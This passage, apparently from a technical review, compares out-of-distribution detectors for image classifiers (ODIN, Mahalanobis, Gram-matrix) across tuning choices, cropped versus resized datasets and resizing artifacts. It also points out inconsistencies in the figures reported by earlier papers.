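| ResNet-34 | SVHN vs TinyImageNet | 79.0% | 82.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| ResNet-34 | SVHN vs LSUN | 74.3% | 77.3% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

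#### Where hidden activations help most

The advantage of the two detectors that use hidden activations depends on the training set. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and LSUN as the out-of-distribution set, ODIN is only one point behind the Mahalanobis detector. When the training set is CIFAR-100, ODIN is 50 points behind. A likely reason is that the CIFAR-100 classifier, which misclassifies over a fifth of its test images, is unsure about many of them. A detector based on the logits, such as ODIN, then needs such a low threshold to accept 95% of the test images that it also accepts most of the LSUN images. Hidden activations can show that an image is unusual even when the classifier is equally unsure about familiar images.

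ODIN adds little on networks trained on SVHN. The baseline already flags 69% to 80% of OOD images on these networks, and ODIN raises this by at most five percentage points. In the earlier version of Lee and colleagues' paper, ODIN's results were identical to the baseline's on four of these six pairs, which suggests that the search for T and ε often found no settings that beat the ordinary softmax score.

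The Gram-matrix detector varies less between networks than ODIN does, at least on the resized sets. Sastry and Oore also ran it on a third network, a 40-layer Wide ResNet with twice the standard width. On CIFAR-10 vs LSUN, it flagged 99.3% of the OOD images with this network, compared with 99.5% on DenseNet and 99.6% on ResNet-34. The rates varied more on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, with 85.6% on the Wide ResNet, 89.3% on DenseNet and 80.8% on ResNet-34.

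#### Where the Mahalanobis detector wins

The Mahalanobis detector beats the Gram-matrix detector by more than ten points in three rows of the table. It leads by 16.4 points on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, by 12.6 on the same pair with ResNet-34, and by 11.1 on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN with ResNet-34.

Tuning on images from the OOD set may have helped the Mahalanobis detector in all three cases, but it probably explains only a small part of the difference on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. In the ablation, replacing ranges with means and variances brought the Gram-matrix detector to within four points of the Mahalanobis detector on both networks, still without using outliers for tuning, so most of the deficit comes from the ranges.

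On CIFAR-100 vs SVHN with ResNet-34, means and variances did far worse than ranges, so the use of ranges cannot explain why the Gram-matrix detector trails the Mahalanobis detector there (80.8% against 91.9%). With DenseNet the order reverses, and the Gram-matrix detector leads by 89.3% to 82.5%. Neither paper explains why the better detector depends on the network.

#### Counting wins

Sastry and Oore compared the detectors on 24 far-OOD pairs, including those with iSUN, which the table above leaves out. By their count, the Gram-matrix detector was best on 15, tied for best on six and second on three. In the conference version, they added eight pairs with cropped sets, and the count became 22, seven and three. Both counts leave out CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and its reverse, on which the detector did poorly.

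The count is inconsistent for small differences. On CIFAR-10 vs LSUN with ResNet-34, the Gram-matrix detector's lead of 99.6% to 98.8% counts as a win. On SVHN vs TinyImageNet with DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector leads by the same margin, 99.9% to 99.1%, but the result counts as a tie. All six ties are small leads for the Mahalanobis detector. If every difference counted, the Gram-matrix detector would have 15 wins and nine losses. If differences under one point were ties for both detectors, it would have 14 wins, seven ties and three losses.

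The pairs are also far from independent, because 18 of the 24 use resized TinyImageNet, LSUN or iSUN, and results on these three sets tend to rise and fall together. Each detector wins three of the other six pairs, which match SVHN with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

The Gram-matrix detector wins more often than the Mahalanobis detector, but its average lead is small. Its mean TNR95 over the table's 18 rows is 94.9%, compared with 94.2% for the Mahalanobis detector. Its wins range from 0.8 to 9.8 points, and its three clear losses are larger than any of them. The average, like the count of wins, depends on which dataset pairs were tested, but a user who expects images like those in the three losing rows would have good reason to choose the Mahalanobis detector.

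### Conflicting figures for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN

For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Sastry and Oore report very different TNR95 figures from Lee and colleagues for the baseline, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, although the AUROCs are identical. Sastry and Oore's TNR95 figures match those in *A Variational Dirichlet Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a classifier that outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities and compared it with the older detectors.

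| Source | TNR95: baseline, ODIN, Mahalanobis | AUROC: baseline, ODIN, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 32.5%, 86.6%, 96.4% | 89.9%, 96.7%, 99.1% |
| Chen, Shen and colleagues | 50.5%, 70.3%, 87.8% | 92.0%, 91.7%, 92.6% |
| Sastry and Oore | 50.5%, 70.3%, 87.8% | 89.9%, 96.7%, 99.1% |

The row in Sastry and Oore's table seems to combine TNR95 figures from one paper with AUROCs from the other. The TNR95 figures also match for resized TinyImageNet and LSUN, so all nine for the older detectors on these three pairs are identical. Two of ODIN's figures for CIFAR-100 match as well. Sastry and Oore do not give the source of the figures, but a table in their appendix lists the same figures beside results for the Dirichlet method. In the notes to their released code, they also direct readers to a separate repository for the older detectors' results on pairs that the Mahalanobis paper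 does not cover, which suggests that they took the other results from published papers instead of rerunning the detectors.

The figures from Chen, Shen and colleagues come from a different experiment. They label the network ResNet-18, not ResNet-34, and note that they copied most results from the original papers. Their three Mahalanobis figures exactly match those in the earlier version of Lee and colleagues' paper for a detector tuned on adversarial images. In their caption, Sastry and Oore instead describe the Mahalanobis detector as tuned on a sample of the OOD set.

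Chen, Shen and colleagues also appear to have swapped two measures when copying Lee and colleagues' results. The Mahalanobis "AUROCs" they list for CIFAR-10 (96.3%, 97.5% and 92.6%) are detection accuracies, and the actual AUROCs were 99.4%, 99.7% and 97.7%. Chen, Shen and colleagues concluded that their own method had the better AUROC, but its values (96.8%, 98.3% and 93.2%) are all lower than the actual Mahalanobis AUROCs.

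The choice of Mahalanobis figure matters most for the Gram-matrix detector's lead. The Gram-matrix detector flags 97.6% of the SVHN images, 9.8 points more than the Mahalanobis figure in Sastry and Oore's table. With Lee and colleagues' figures, the two detectors are close to a tie on this pair, because the lead is 1.2 points over their final figure and 0.2 points over the 97.4% in their earlier version. Sastry and Oore's appendix gives the Gram-matrix detector 98.1% for the same network and pair, about half a point higher.

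The lead over ODIN also shrinks, from 27 points to 11, while the lead over the baseline grows from 47 to 65. The Gram-matrix detector still ranks first, so the count of 15 wins does not change. The Mahalanobis detector's average over the 18 rows rises to 94.7%, almost the same as the Gram-matrix detector's 94.9%.

If the 87.8% does come from a detector tuned without SVHN images, the larger lead comes from the fairer comparison for a user with no examples of the OOD images, because the Gram-matrix detector uses none either. The 96.4% is the right comparison for a user with 1,000 of them.

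### What an inventor's comparison can establish

These comparisons are good evidence of large differences between detectors. Most rows of the four-detector table compare the detectors on the same classifier. On DenseNet with CIFAR-100 vs LSUN, the two detectors that use hidden activations flag over 90% of the images. ODIN flags 41% in one paper and 56% in the other, so differences in how it was run can't plausibly explain the gap.

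These comparisons are weak evidence for small differences. Researchers have more reason to refine their own detector than to find the best settings for a competitor's, and ODIN's results varied by up to 15 points depending on the paper or the version. Most of the Gram-matrix detector's leads over the Mahalanobis detector are under six points. Sastry and Oore's ten repetitions of each test changed only the held-out images. All the results in their main table come from six trained networks, one for each combination of design and training set, so the repetitions do not measure how much retraining the networks would change the results.

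The Gram-matrix detector was not tuned on outliers, which counts in its favour because it usually matches or beats detectors that were. But OOD images did influence its design. Sastry and Oore introduced the higher-order matrices after analysing how OOD images had escaped an earlier version, and they chose ranges after seeing problems with means and variances in early experiments. A test on OOD datasets that played no part in those decisions would be stronger evidence that the detector works on unfamiliar images in general.

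## Experiments that change the tuning data

In the comparisons above, Liang et al. and Lee et al. tuned their detectors on 1,000 images from each OOD set and tested them on other images from the same set. Sastry and Oore set theirs up using only in-distribution images.

### Why layer weights depend on the outliers

Fitting the layer weights makes the Mahalanobis detector partly a supervised classifier, because the logistic regression learns from labelled examples to distinguish, say, CIFAR-10 from SVHN. ODIN's search also uses labelled examples, but it only chooses one of ten temperatures and one of 21 perturbation sizes, so it cannot give more weight to the part of the network that responds to house numbers.

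An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a detector combines the scores of two layers. For familiar images, both scores follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Images from OOD set A average −4 in the first layer and 0 in the second, while images from set B average 1 and −4, with the same spread. Logistic regression would give the following weights, up to a common factor:

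| Tuning outliers | Weights | TNR95 on A | TNR95 on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 1 and 0 | 99% | 0.4% |
| Set B | −1 and 4 | 0.4% | 99% |
| None (equal weights) | 1 and 1 | 88% | 68% |

Each fitted detector is nearly perfect on the outliers it was tuned on and useless on the others, while equal weights give a fair result on both. Testing only on the set that supplied the tuning outliers hides the fitted detectors' weakness.

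### Tuning on adversarial images

Lee and colleagues repeated their comparison without using OOD images for tuning, since a user might have none. They instead altered in-distribution images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that ODIN's perturbation reverses. They tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector to separate the original images from the altered ones, then tested both on real OOD sets.

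The table gives the resulting TNR95, with the difference from the value obtained by tuning on the OOD set in brackets. The baseline and the Gram-matrix detector need no outliers, so their figures are unchanged.

| Network | Pair | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 40.2% | 70.5% (−15.7) | 89.6% (−1.2) | 96.1% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | 58.9% | 87.1% (−5.3) | 94.9% (−0.1) | 98.8% |
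| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 vs LSUN | 66.6% | 92.9% (−3.3) | 97.2% (0) | 99.5% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 26.7% | 39.8% (−30.8) | 62.2% (−20.3) | 89.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | 17.6% | 43.2% (+0.6) | 87.2% (+0.6) | 95.7% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 vs LSUN | 16.7% | 42.1% (+0.9) | 91.4% (0) | 97.2% |
| DenseNet | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 69.3% (−2.4) | 97.5% (+0.7) | 80.4% |
| DenseNet | SVHN vs TinyImageNet | 79.8% | 79.8% (−4.3) | 99.9% (0) | 99.1% |
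| DenseNet | SVHN vs LSUN | 77.1% | 77.1% (−4.0) | 100% (0) | 99.5% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 32.5% | 40.3% (−46.3) | 75.8% (−20.6) | 97.6% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | 44.7% | 69.6% (−2.9) | 95.5% (−1.6) | 98.7% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 vs LSUN | 45.4% | 70.0% (−3.8) | 98.1% (−0.8) | 99.6% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 20.3% | 12.2% (−50.5) | 41.9% (−50.0) | 80.8% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | 20.4% | 33.5% (−15.7) | 70.3% (−20.6) | 94.8% |
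| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 vs LSUN | 18.8% | 31.6% (−14.0) | 56.6% (−34.3) | 96.6% |
| ResNet-34 | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 79.8% (0) | 94.1% (−4.3) | 85.8% |
| ResNet-34 | SVHN vs TinyImageNet | 79.0% | 80.5% (−1.6) | 99.2% (−0.7) | 99.3% |
| ResNet-34 | SVHN vs LSUN | 74.3% | 76.3% (−1.0) | 99.9% (0) | 99.6% |

The effect of tuning without OOD images varies widely. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector's score falls from 96.4% to 75.8% with ResNet-34 but only from 90.8% to 89.6% with DenseNet. Its score changes by less than two points in 12 of the 18 rows and falls by 20 points or more in five. All five involve a network trained on CIFAR-100, SVHN as the OOD set, or both.

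ODIN's worst result is on ResNet-34 with CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, where it drops from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the baseline's 20.3%. The search included T = 1 and ε = 0, which together reproduce the baseline, so tuning on adversarial images selected settings that performed worse than an available alternative. ODIN's figures are identical to the baseline's on the DenseNet trained on SVHN, which suggests that the search chose T = 1 and ε = 0 there.

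Lee and colleagues write that the Mahalanobis detector keeps its performance when tuned without OOD images and beats an ODIN tuned on them. The second claim holds in 15 rows but fails in three of the four CIFAR vs SVHN rows. For example, with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector tuned on adversarial images flags 75.8% of the SVHN images, while the ODIN tuned on SVHN flags 86.6%.

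Performance may drop most on SVHN because weights fitted to adversarial images favour layers that are less useful for detecting SVHN. Early layers often worked best for images made with another attack, DeepFool, as they did for TinyImageNet and LSUN but apparently not for SVHN. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 lost almost no performance on SVHN, while the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 also lost a lot on TinyImageNet and LSUN.

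### Moving ODIN's settings between OOD sets

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's T and ε on one OOD set, tested on the others, and wrote that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". Their networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and two of their seven OOD sets were random noise.

On DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets led to the same settings, so the choice among them made no difference. The seventh, cropped LSUN, led to settings with an ε of zero. These settings lowered TNR95 from 95.2% to 89.6% on resized LSUN and from 93.7% to 87.4% on iSUN.

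Wide ResNet-28-10 is a better test, because different sets of tuning outliers led to different values of ε. The table gives its TNR95 for each set. "Other photographs" covers the remaining TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN sets, except cropped LSUN.

| Test set | Baseline | Tuned on the same set | Other photographs | Noise | Cropped LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 61.1% | 76.6% | 75.5–76.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
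| TinyImageNet, resized | 54.4% | 74.5% | 74.2–74.5% | 72.1% | 67.1% |
| LSUN, cropped | 65.0% | 78.2% | 68.7–71.9% | 70.3% | – |
| LSUN, resized | 65.0% | 82.4% | 81.1–82.0% | 80.9% | 74.4% |
| iSUN | 59.4% | 78.7% | 78.1–78.3% | 77.2% | 71.1% |

Changing the outliers used for tuning worsens results by at most about three points, except when cropped LSUN is involved. Settings tuned on cropped LSUN do seven or eight points worse on the resized sets, and settings tuned on the other sets do six to ten points worse on cropped LSUN. Every transferred setting still beats the baseline.

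Liang and colleagues also varied the number of tuning outliers from 200 to 2,000, using the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The results were stable above about 1,000. This is statistically plausible. If the true TNR95 is 92.5%, an estimate from 1,000 OOD images has a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with 1.9 points for 200 images. With fewer images, the search is more likely to select an ε that scored well by chance.

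#### Why both findings can hold

The two papers agree fairly well where their experiments overlap. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN lost 5.3 points on resized TinyImageNet and 3.3 on resized LSUN with adversarial tuning. It lost slightly more, 7.4 and 5.6 points, when tuned on cropped LSUN. Most of the sharp decline that Lee and colleagues found was on SVHN or on networks trained on CIFAR-100, and the transfer test included neither.

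The settings Liang and colleagues list for their other networks suggest that tuned settings would have transferred less well there. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on either noise set gave T = 1 instead of 1000, which turns off temperature scaling. In the split-CIFAR-100 experiment on DenseNet, tuning on the withheld classes gave T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, while tuning on photographs from other datasets gave T = 1000 and an ε at least ten times larger. So ODIN's settings transfer between OOD sets whose best settings are similar, and the CIFAR-10 experiment contained mostly such sets.

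A change in tuning data can harm the Mahalanobis detector more, because its layer weights must transfer as well as ε. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) had proposed testing on a third dataset, since the outliers a system meets in use may differ from those available for tuning. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) applied this approach to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It reports that the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC changed significantly with the tuning set, and that its results on the remaining sets were widely scattered. The paper proposes a competing detector with nothing to tune, which was a reason to look for this weakness, but the result is consistent with the losses under adversarial tuning.

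With weights fitted to adversarial images, the Mahalanobis detector flagged at least 94% of OOD images in ten of the 18 rows above. Sastry and Oore's claim that detectors trained on one OOD set do not transfer to another is therefore too strong.

### The detectors without tuning outliers

The ranking on CIFAR changes when all the detectors are tuned without OOD images. The Gram-matrix detector beats the adversarially tuned Mahalanobis detector by between 1.5 and 40 points in all 12 rows with a network trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Over those rows, the Gram-matrix detector averages 95.4% and the Mahalanobis detector averages 80.1%, down from 92.5% when it was tuned on each OOD set.

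The biggest reversal is on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN with ResNet-34. The Mahalanobis detector scores 91.9% when tuned with SVHN images but only 41.9% without them, well below the Gram-matrix detector's 80.8%. ODIN scores lower still, and the Gram-matrix detector beats it in every row of the table.

On networks trained on SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector still flags more CIFAR-10 images than the Gram-matrix detector: 97.5% compared with 80.4% on DenseNet, and 94.1% compared with 85.8% on ResNet-34. Its lead on this pair therefore did not come from access to CIFAR-10 images, which supports the earlier explanation that the Gram-matrix detector does worse because of its ranges. In the other four rows, the two detectors are within a percentage point of each other.

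This comparison depends both on the detectors and on how well adversarial images replace real outliers. A better substitute might remove part of the 15-point gap on the CIFAR networks. But even when tuned on the OOD set itself, the Mahalanobis detector had a lower average than the Gram-matrix detector.

### Choosing settings without outliers

A user with no OOD images can avoid tuning by choosing the Gram-matrix detector or by fixing another detector's settings in advance. One option is ODIN with T = 1000 and ε = 0, the settings from cropped LSUN. These settings kept most of ODIN's gain over the baseline in the transfer test, although researchers only know that T = 1000 works well because they tried it on OOD images. *Generalized ODIN* also needs no OOD images for tuning, but it changes the classifier.

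The alternative is to make substitute outliers. Random noise costs nothing to produce, but the ODIN results suggest that it is safe for some networks and not for others. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, compared noise and FGSM images with a third substitute, images from withheld training classes. Their method works as follows:

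1. Withhold some classes at random and train a new network on the rest.
2. Repeat this with different random choices of classes.
3. Find the detector settings that best separate the withheld classes from the others, on average over all these networks.
4. Use those settings on the original network, which was trained on every class.

They also choose how many classes to withhold, by measuring the detector's performance on fresh samples. The method needs no outside images, but it requires training 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10 and 80 for CIFAR-100.

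Mondal and colleagues tested five newer detectors on ResNet-18. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. ReAct, ASH, VRA and PLF each reshape the activations differently before scoring. The table gives the AUROC with SVHN as the OOD set.

| Detector | Number of settings | CIFAR-10: noise | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: withheld classes | CIFAR-100: noise | CIFAR-100: FGSM | CIFAR-100: withheld classes |
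|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| ReAct | 1 | 88.9% | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 83.7% |
| ASH | 1 | 73.3% | 81.0% | 76.3% | 81.1% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| VRA | 3 | 74.7% | 88.9% | 91.5% | 74.8% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| PLF | 7 | 87.8% | 87.2% | 91.6% | 67.6% | 81.8% | 83.2% |

VRA and PLF, the two detectors with several settings, depend most on the choice of substitute tuning data. Withheld classes gave each of them the best AUROC on ten of the 12 pairs of training and OOD sets (two training sets, six OOD sets), but did so for ASH on only four. The number of settings is not the only factor, because ASH has just one and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN still varies by almost eight points.

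Tuning on real outliers still worked slightly better in some cases. Tuning PLF on TinyImageNet images instead of withheld CIFAR-10 classes raised its average AUROC from 86.8% to 89.7% on near-OOD sets and from 90.6% to 92.7% on far-OOD sets. TinyImageNet was also one of the near-OOD test sets, so part of the first gain may come from tuning and testing on the same source. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the two tuning methods gave averages within 1.3 points of each other for all five detectors.

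Mondal and colleagues did not test ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector or the Gram-matrix detector. They present tuning OOD detectors on adversarial images as a new idea, although Lee and colleagues had done so in 2018. Tuning on withheld classes looks promising for the Mahalanobis layer weights, since VRA and PLF also have several settings to fit, but it looks like a poor choice for ODIN on far-OOD images. In the split-CIFAR-100 experiment, withheld classes led to settings close to those of the softmax baseline, whereas tuning on resized TinyImageNet raised DenseNet's TNR95 on those images from the baseline's 15.6% to 53.7%.

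A rule of thumb may be enough to tune a detector with one setting. Liang, Hou and colleagues chose how many logits LogitGap should average by using synthetic outliers made from in-distribution data, and the number was close to the one chosen using several real OOD sets. Setting it to 20% of the number of classes also worked well, with both 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Tuning on real outliers nevertheless remains common in 2026, although papers now choose the outliers more carefully. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that some earlier studies tuned directly on test samples, and instead tunes on outliers that share no classes with the OOD test images. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tunes every detector on a shared benchmark's validation images, which include OOD images. In its ImageNet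 experiments, however, it searches 80 combinations of settings for its own detector and three for ReAct.

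## Experiments that change the out-of-distribution images

Cropping OOD images from large photographs, instead of shrinking the photographs whole, changes which detectors work well. With the same DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN flags 41.2% of the resized LSUN images and 57.8% of those cropped from the same photographs. The Mahalanobis detector's rate falls from 91.4% to 42.1%, and the Gram-matrix detector's from 97.2% to 65.5%.

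### Resized and cropped images

The table gives the TNR95 for DenseNet. The figures come from Sastry and Oore, except for the "ODIN, 2017" column, which comes from Liang and colleagues.

| Training set | OOD set | Baseline | ODIN | ODIN, 2017 | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 66.6% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 51.8% | 70.6% | 91.3% | 48.2% | 88.4% |
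| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 58.9% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 56.7% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 84.2% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 17.6% | 41.2% | 56.0% | 91.4% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, cropped | 28.6% | 57.8% | 82.4% | 42.1% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 17.6% | 42.6% | 55.7% | 86.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 24.6% | 51.0% | 82.7% | 60.1% | 89.0% |

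The Mahalanobis and Gram-matrix detectors, which use hidden activations, do worse on the cropped version of every set. The same happens on ResNet-34. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, cropping LSUN lowers the Mahalanobis detector from 90.9% to 64.8% and the Gram-matrix detector from 96.6% to 64.8%. ODIN does better on cropped images when the training set is CIFAR-100, but usually worse when it is CIFAR-10.

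With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, the Mahalanobis detector flags only 48.2% of cropped LSUN images, fewer than the softmax baseline, even though it was tuned on images from that cropped set.

The two papers' ODIN figures differ by 9 to 32 points on the cropped sets. Their baseline figures differ by 2 to 9 points on those sets but agree to within a point on the resized sets, so the two groups may have processed the cropped images differently. On CIFAR-100 vs cropped LSUN, where the baselines are only two points apart, the 2017 figure would put ODIN 17 points ahead of the Gram-matrix detector instead of 8 points behind.

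### The distance between image sets

One might expect cropped images to be easier to detect, because they are less like CIFAR images by the measure that Liang and colleagues used, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between two images,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as their pixel values move apart. The constant σ depends on the median distance between images. For two sets V and W, with bars for averages over pairs of different images,

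$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(V,W)=\overline{k(v,v')}+\overline{k(w,w')}-2\,\overline{k(v,w)}.$$

If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal, so the result is close to zero. If images resemble others in their own set more than they resemble images in the other set, the result is positive.

LSUN's MMD from CIFAR-100 is 0.43 for cropped images and 0.12 for resized ones. For TinyImageNet, the values are 0.41 and 0.088. Liang and colleagues suggest that a cropped image contains only local detail, whereas a resized one keeps the overall layout of the scene, as CIFAR images do. They also split CIFAR-100 into 80 training classes (CIFAR-80) and the other 20 (CIFAR-20), and measured the distances from CIFAR-80.

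| OOD set | MMD from CIFAR-80 | Baseline TNR95 | ODIN TNR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 0.43 | 32.9% | 79.1% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.40 | 27.1% | 77.3% |
| LSUN, resized | 0.120 | 15.1% | 54.1% |
| iSUN, resized | 0.116 | 13.9% | 49.8% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.095 | 15.6% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.057 | 15.9% | 18.9% |

For ODIN on this DenseNet, the MMD predicts the large differences in detection but not the small ones. It predicts less well when the training set is CIFAR-10, where ODIN flags more of the resized LSUN images (96.2%) than of the cropped ones (91.3%). For the Mahalanobis and Gram-matrix detectors, its predictions are backwards, since both do better on the resized sets, which are closer to CIFAR. These detectors must be using some difference that the MMD hardly reflects.

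### Resizing artifacts

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, identified a likely candidate. They found that the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images contain artificial noise, which they attribute to "broken image operations". To test whether the noise alone gives the images away, they built a detector that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called the total variation:

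$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2.$$

The detector scores an image by the absolute difference between its total variation and the average for the training images, so it flags images that are unusually rough or smooth. The table lists its AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the training set next to Sastry and Oore's figures for DenseNet.

| OOD set | Smoothness score | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram |
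|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 95.7% | 95.4% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 90.5% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 89.9% | 95.5% | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 89.3% | 90.2% | 58.5% | 72.0% |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1% | – | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8% | – | – | – | – |

On resized LSUN, a single number computed from the pixels detects out-of-distribution images as well as the softmax baseline does. A detector could therefore score high on this set without using any information about what the images show.

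The corrected sets, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), use a standard PyTorch resizing function. The first has 1,000 images from each of LSUN's ten classes. The second has 10,000 images from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, without the four classes that overlap CIFAR-10: airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner. On both sets the smoothness score is close to chance. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also describes unintended artifacts in the older files and uses the corrected sets instead.

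A rough calculation shows how such noise can change one measure a lot and another very little. Suppose pixel values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.25, and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95. The squared distance between two unrelated 32×32 colour images is then about 384. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to one of them increases this by about 8, or 2%, so the MMD barely changes. But the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels rises by 80%, from 0.00625 to 0.01125. The filters in a network's first layers also compare neighbouring pixels, and both hidden-activation detectors often worked best with early layers.

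#### The same photographs, resized in four ways

The corrected sets contain different photographs from the original ones, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of resizing. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, tested this more directly by shrinking 10,000 LSUN test images with four methods from the Pillow image library. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one original pixel for each new one, so shrinking a 256×256 image to 32×32 discards 63 of every 64 pixels and produces jagged edges and speckle. The bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods average over neighbouring pixels and mostly avoid these artifacts.

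The table gives the TNR95 on ResNet-34. The energy score, another detector based on logits, takes the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.

| Training set | Detector | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 58.5% | 52.2% | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 71.4% | 65.5% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram | 98.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
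| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 31.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 47.6% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram | 61.3% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 24.0% |

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the Gram-matrix detector scores 40 points higher than the softmax baseline on the nearest-neighbour images but 3.5 points lower on the bicubic images. Its AUROC falls from 99.2% on the nearest-neighbour images to 90.6% on the bicubic images, where the baseline reaches 92.2%.

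Anirudh and Thiagarajan ran the Gram-matrix detector without its layer normalisation, which explains its low 61.3% with CIFAR-100. Their nearest-neighbour results closely match those that Sastry and Oore obtained without normalisation on the usual resized LSUN set (98.0% for CIFAR-10 and 62.4% for CIFAR-100). This agreement suggests that Anirudh and Thiagarajan ran the detector correctly and that the usual files have much the same artifacts as nearest-neighbour resizing. Normalisation might improve the CIFAR-100 results on cleanly resized images. It probably would not restore the 45 points lost with CIFAR-10, because it made little difference when CIFAR-10 was tested against LSUN.

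The artifacts also help detectors that use only logits. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the energy score loses about 30 points when the out-of-distribution images are resized more cleanly, and the baseline loses 11 to 15. The artifacts must therefore affect the whole network, even if their effect is clearest in the early layers.

The experiment did not include ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis detector probably depends on the artifacts too, because it often uses the early layers and loses even more than the Gram-matrix detector on most of the cropped sets. It is less clear how much ODIN depends on them.

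Resizing artifacts do not explain every success on these datasets. The Gram-matrix detector still flags 96.7% of cropped TinyImageNet images when the network is trained on CIFAR-10 and 89.0% when it is trained on CIFAR-100, and cropping does not shrink the image. The cropped patches may have unusual statistics of their own, though, because a small piece of a large photograph is often a smooth stretch of wall or sky. The resized sets account for eight of the 12 rows for CIFAR-trained networks in the four-detector comparison, and those rows now look like poor evidence that a detector would flag ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things.

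### Near-OOD images

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share a source and a format, so resizing artifacts cannot separate them. The smoothness score distinguishes them with an AUROC of only 52.1%, so their roughness is nearly identical. The table gives Sastry and Oore's AUROCs for the two near-OOD pairs, with TNR95 in brackets.

| Network | Pair | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
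| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 89.3% (40.3%) | 90.2% (53.1%) | 58.5% (14.5%) | 72.0% (26.7%) |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 86.4% (33.3%) | 85.8% (42.0%) | 88.2% (41.6%) | 79.0% (32.9%) |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 75.9% (18.9%) | 74.2% (16.8%) | 60.1% (7.7%) | 64.2% (10.6%) |
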